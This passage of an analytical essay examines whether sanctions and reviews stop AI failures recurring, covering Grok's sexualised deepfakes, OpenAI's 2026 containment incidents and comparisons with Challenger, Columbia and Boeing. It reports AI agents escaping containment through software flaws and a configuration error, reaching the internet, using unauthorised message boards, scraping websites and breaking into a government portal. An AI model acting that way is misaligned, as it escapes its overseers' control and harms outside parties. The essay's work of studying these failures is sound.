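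Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November 2026, reject xAI's explanation that "bad actors" misused Grok. Virginia alleges that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen restrictions on images while xAI trailed its rivals, and that the safety team had only two or three people. If Musk did so, the repairs made in 2025 could not have prevented the 2026 failure, because they were meant to stop changes that management did not want.

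The US Justice Department argued in August that users alone were to blame, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. Users who requested illegal images are responsible for their requests, but that does not settle whether the company could have prevented the images from being made.

X's restrictions reduced the number of sexualised images that Grok's public account produced (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*). But when nine reporters tested Grok after X announced the restrictions, for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), it still sometimes produced such images, even when they said the subject had not consented. Virginia's investigators reported in November that Grok still sexualised ordinary photographs. Whether a study finds that the restrictions worked therefore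 depends on whether it counts images or tests if Grok can still make them.

Regulators obtained further changes without imposing a penalty. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January and had reached no finding by October. By then X had closed a gap that Ofcom had discovered in its age checks and had restricted pornographic content on the separate Grok app for British users. X restricted the app even though Ofcom said gaps in the law prevented it from investigating how the app created illegal images. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Mann 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*), so this was persuasion backed by a serious threat, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

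The European Commission had longer to act. According to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, it asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts in September 2025, four months before opening a formal investigation that also covered the images. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. The investigation was still open in December 2026. The September request evidently did not prevent the next failure, but nobody knows whether a fine at that point would have.

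### OpenAI's repairs and the failure of 20 September

OpenAI published its repair plan for the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026. Twenty-five days later, a research model gained limited internet access. This partly repeated the July outcome, because an agent again reached a network that OpenAI had meant to keep out of its reach, but the immediate cause was different. In July the agents exploited flaws unknown to the software's developers, whereas in September the model used a configuration error that OpenAI could in principle have found by checking its own settings.

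OpenAI's changes to how it responds to incidents seem to have worked better than its changes to containment. The company stopped work, which it had not done in June, and no public evidence shows that the model broke into another company's production systems this time. But one case isn't enough to establish that the new rules caused the faster response, since OpenAI's staff would have been more alert after the summer's publicity anyway.

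OpenAI's break-out tests after the September failure found further weaknesses, even though it had done two weeks of security work in August. Either the August work did not include as thorough a search, or the search missed these weaknesses. The August repairs probably did not fix the organisational cause, which was that OpenAI did not know how its own environments could fail.

Several other incidents became public in September but cannot count against those repairs because they had happened earlier.

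| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Does it test the August repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the German programming wiki | May to July | Early September | No |
| Break-in at an Australian government portal | June | 23 September | No |
| Collection of data from 55 websites | March to 20 September | Autumn | Only the activity after the repairs |
| Internet access through a configuration error | 20 September | Late September | Yes |

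Much of the rise in disclosed incidents after OpenAI promised to improve came from searching old records, so a chart by disclosure date would misleadingly show its record deteriorating sharply. The data collection is stronger evidence of a continuing problem, because it went on after the August report. It ended on the day OpenAI paused its most capable models, which suggests that the pause stopped it after the repairs had failed to.

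### Challenger and Columbia

Spaceflight has a much longer record of what happens after a major inquiry. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found O-ring damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them.

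In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened and called the process the "normalisation of deviance". Engineers found damage that the design was not supposed to allow, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle's safe return from its next flight seemed to confirm their conclusion, so the next damage looked less alarming. Over several years they came to accept evidence that would have shocked them at the start.

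Vaughan argued that the people who decided to launch Challenger had mostly followed NASA's rules, so firing them would have left in place the conditions that led to the decision, much as Reason would have predicted. Her argument is a weaker defence of what the managers did the night before the launch, because engineers had given them a specific warning.

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint that held the O-rings and created a new safety office at its headquarters. It then flew 87 successful missions. But on 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

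The joint that was the immediate cause of the *Challenger* accident did not fail again after NASA repaired it. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA had never fixed the accident's institutional causes. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the board had usable images. NASA's original design did not allow this, but the shuttles kept returning, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 foam hit one of the shuttle *Atlantis*'s boosters. Managers decided not to class this as a serious anomaly and kept flying. The safety organisation still depended on the shuttle programme for much of its money, so it was poorly placed to stop a launch.

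OpenAI's staff may have gone through something similar in the summer of 2026, when they saw agents using unauthorised message boards and treated it as a research matter. The comparison is tentative, because NASA's habits developed over years and OpenAI has not published its employees' reasoning. NASA's record also shows that a failed organisational reform can look successful for a long time. Judged by fatal accidents, NASA's reform appeared to work for 17 years, even though foam strikes on most flights were a warning sign.

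### What organisations learn from failure

Two statistical studies suggest that organisations learn from accidents under some conditions. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied orbital launch attempts worldwide, from the first satellite in 1957 to the early 2000s. They estimated how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

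Organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and the benefit of a failure faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and their previous experience. A failure gives engineers a reason to question what they believed, whereas a success encourages them to leave things alone. For example, the October 2002 mission of *Atlantis* counted as a success, and NASA learned too little from the foam loss.

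The finding may not fully apply to AI. Everyone knows a launch has failed when the rocket explodes, but OpenAI's agents were online without permission for weeks before leaders understood what was happening. A company can't learn from a failure it has recorded as a successful test. Launch organisations also improve for other reasons, such as abandoning a bad design, and a study of past launches can't fully separate these from learning.

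Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) examined accidents and less serious incidents at US commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997. It found that airlines whose past errors had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. The researchers argue that varied causes force an airline to investigate more deeply, while a run of similar ones makes it easy to settle for blaming the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines, which had a narrower range of operations. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

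This gives some support to reviews that look beyond the person closest to the failure. xAI attributed its first two Grok failures to individuals, and its explanation of the first did not lead to a fix that prevented the second. However, the study measured the variety of causes and did not compare reviews that avoided blame with reviews that assigned it. Neither study tested whether punishment helped, so they can't settle the argument between supporters of just culture and those who want managers to face penalties.

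### Boeing's agreement

Boeing's case is a test of whether a legal sanction prevents a repeat. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator, the FAA, about that software. Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, the same type of agreement that Cruise later accepted over its false crash report.

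The agreement required Boeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, but less than 10% of that, $243.6 million, was a criminal fine. Most of the rest compensated airlines, and $500 million went to victims' families. Boeing also had to strengthen its fraud-prevention programme and report on it for three years, without an independent monitor.

On 5 January 2024, two days before that period ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing, and the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. The accident is evidence that punishing one kind of misconduct may leave other weaknesses in the same company untouched. Critics took it as proof that the agreement had failed, but it is weaker evidence of that because the agreement concerned deception of a regulator, not assembly faults.

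More damagingly, the department itself concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing disputed this but agreed in July to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for commitments worth more than $1.1 billion, including new fines, compensation and spending on safety, and the judge dismissed the charge that November.

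Breaching the agreement therefore cost Boeing money but did not lead to a criminal conviction. Other companies could reasonably conclude that the threat behind such agreements is weaker than it looks. The FAA dealt with the faulty software more directly by grounding the aircraft for 20 months and requiring changes before it could fly again. Like California's suspension of Cruise, the grounding stopped the dangerous activity, whereas the prosecution dealt mainly with what Boeing had told the government.

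### Whether incidents trigger legal duties

A law cannot prevent a repeat if nobody carries out the duties it creates. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines whether companies carry out theirs, using 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 selected from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The study excluded scams, copyright disputes and malicious misuse, among other things. Excluding malicious misuse would remove one of the most serious failures of the period if one accepts xAI's account of the 2026 images.

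The researchers compared the incidents with duties in the EU's AI Act and data-protection law (GDPR), and in a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They used software to search reports for signs that a company had done what each provision asks. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that the company had withdrawn a system. Each incident then received one of four codes for a provision: compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence.

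| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release | 77.1% of incidents |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report under the AI Act | 82.9% of incidents to which the duty applied |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% of incidents |
| Too little evidence to judge GDPR compliance | 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered |

Companies often withdrew a system after harm had occurred, but public reports seldom showed that they had monitored it beforehand. Similarly, X imposed its main restrictions on Grok's images only after a public outcry.

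"Non-compliant" does not mean illegal here. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that their coding does not replace a legal judgment, and a company may have filed a confidential report that no journalist saw. The AI Act was adopted in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when most of the incidents happened. The NIST framework is voluntary, so ignoring it is not illegal.

Companies' own monitoring found only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, regulators and others found the rest. Of the incidents found internally, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses many incidents that companies found and fixed quietly.

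The study also used the method of detection as part of the evidence for whether a company had met its duty to monitor, so an incident that a company detected itself was more likely to count as compliant, almost by definition. A regulator therefore can't use the gap of roughly 17 times to estimate how much compliance would improve with better monitoring. The study didn't follow companies after an incident, so it provides no evidence about repeats.

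### Why the record is hard to read

Even a careful before-and-after comparison can mislead, for the same reason that Edmondson's better-led hospital units recorded more errors. The number on record is

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected.

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 20. It then improves both its safeguards and its monitoring. The next year it has 60 incidents and detects half, so it records 30. Recorded incidents have risen by 50% even though actual incidents have fallen by 40%.

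Differences in severity can also make it hard to tell whether punishment works. Regulators and boards respond most harshly to the worst events, which often happen at companies with the deepest problems. If those companies later have more incidents than others, the punishment may look useless or even harmful when it helped. Punishment can also look more effective than it was. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever anyone does, so a fine imposed after the worst year can get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

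The evidence also comes from very few cases. Grok's failures all occurred at one company under one owner, and OpenAI's August repairs had one clear public test within a month. Such cases can show that a repair missed a particular cause, but they cannot give a reliable estimate of how often failures recur.

A better study would compare outside investigations with developers' own reviews. Regulators in several countries could require the largest developers to report every case in which an agent acted outside its limits, using a shared definition. Outsiders would investigate all of the worst incidents. For moderately severe incidents, a lottery would decide whether outsiders or the developer investigated, so that the two groups being compared would be similar in severity.

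The main outcome would be the share of incidents followed within 12 months by another at the same developer with the same organisational cause. Researchers would date each incident by when it happened, so that old events found late did not count as repeats. A separate panel would have to determine the causes of incidents in both groups from the same kinds of records, without knowing who had conducted each review. Otherwise, outside investigators, who may look harder at management, would identify more organisational causes, and the incidents they reviewed would appear to repeat more often. Independent testers could also run the same escape tests at every developer each quarter, to give a measure that does not depend on how well the developer monitors itself.

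The study would need many incidents. If p₁ and p₂ are the repeat rates in the two groups, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of incidents led to a repeat after a developer's own review and 20% after an outside one, n would be about 80. OpenAI alone told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, so 160 cases across the industry is a plausible number. But incidents at one developer share the same managers and software, which makes them less informative than the same number at unrelated companies. An outside investigation of one incident might also improve how the developer handled the rest, and the study would then understate its benefit.

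Choosing at random which companies to fine or which executives to dismiss would be unfair, so researchers would have to study those sanctions by comparing places where penalties took effect at different times. This is difficult when the same few developers operate in all of those places.
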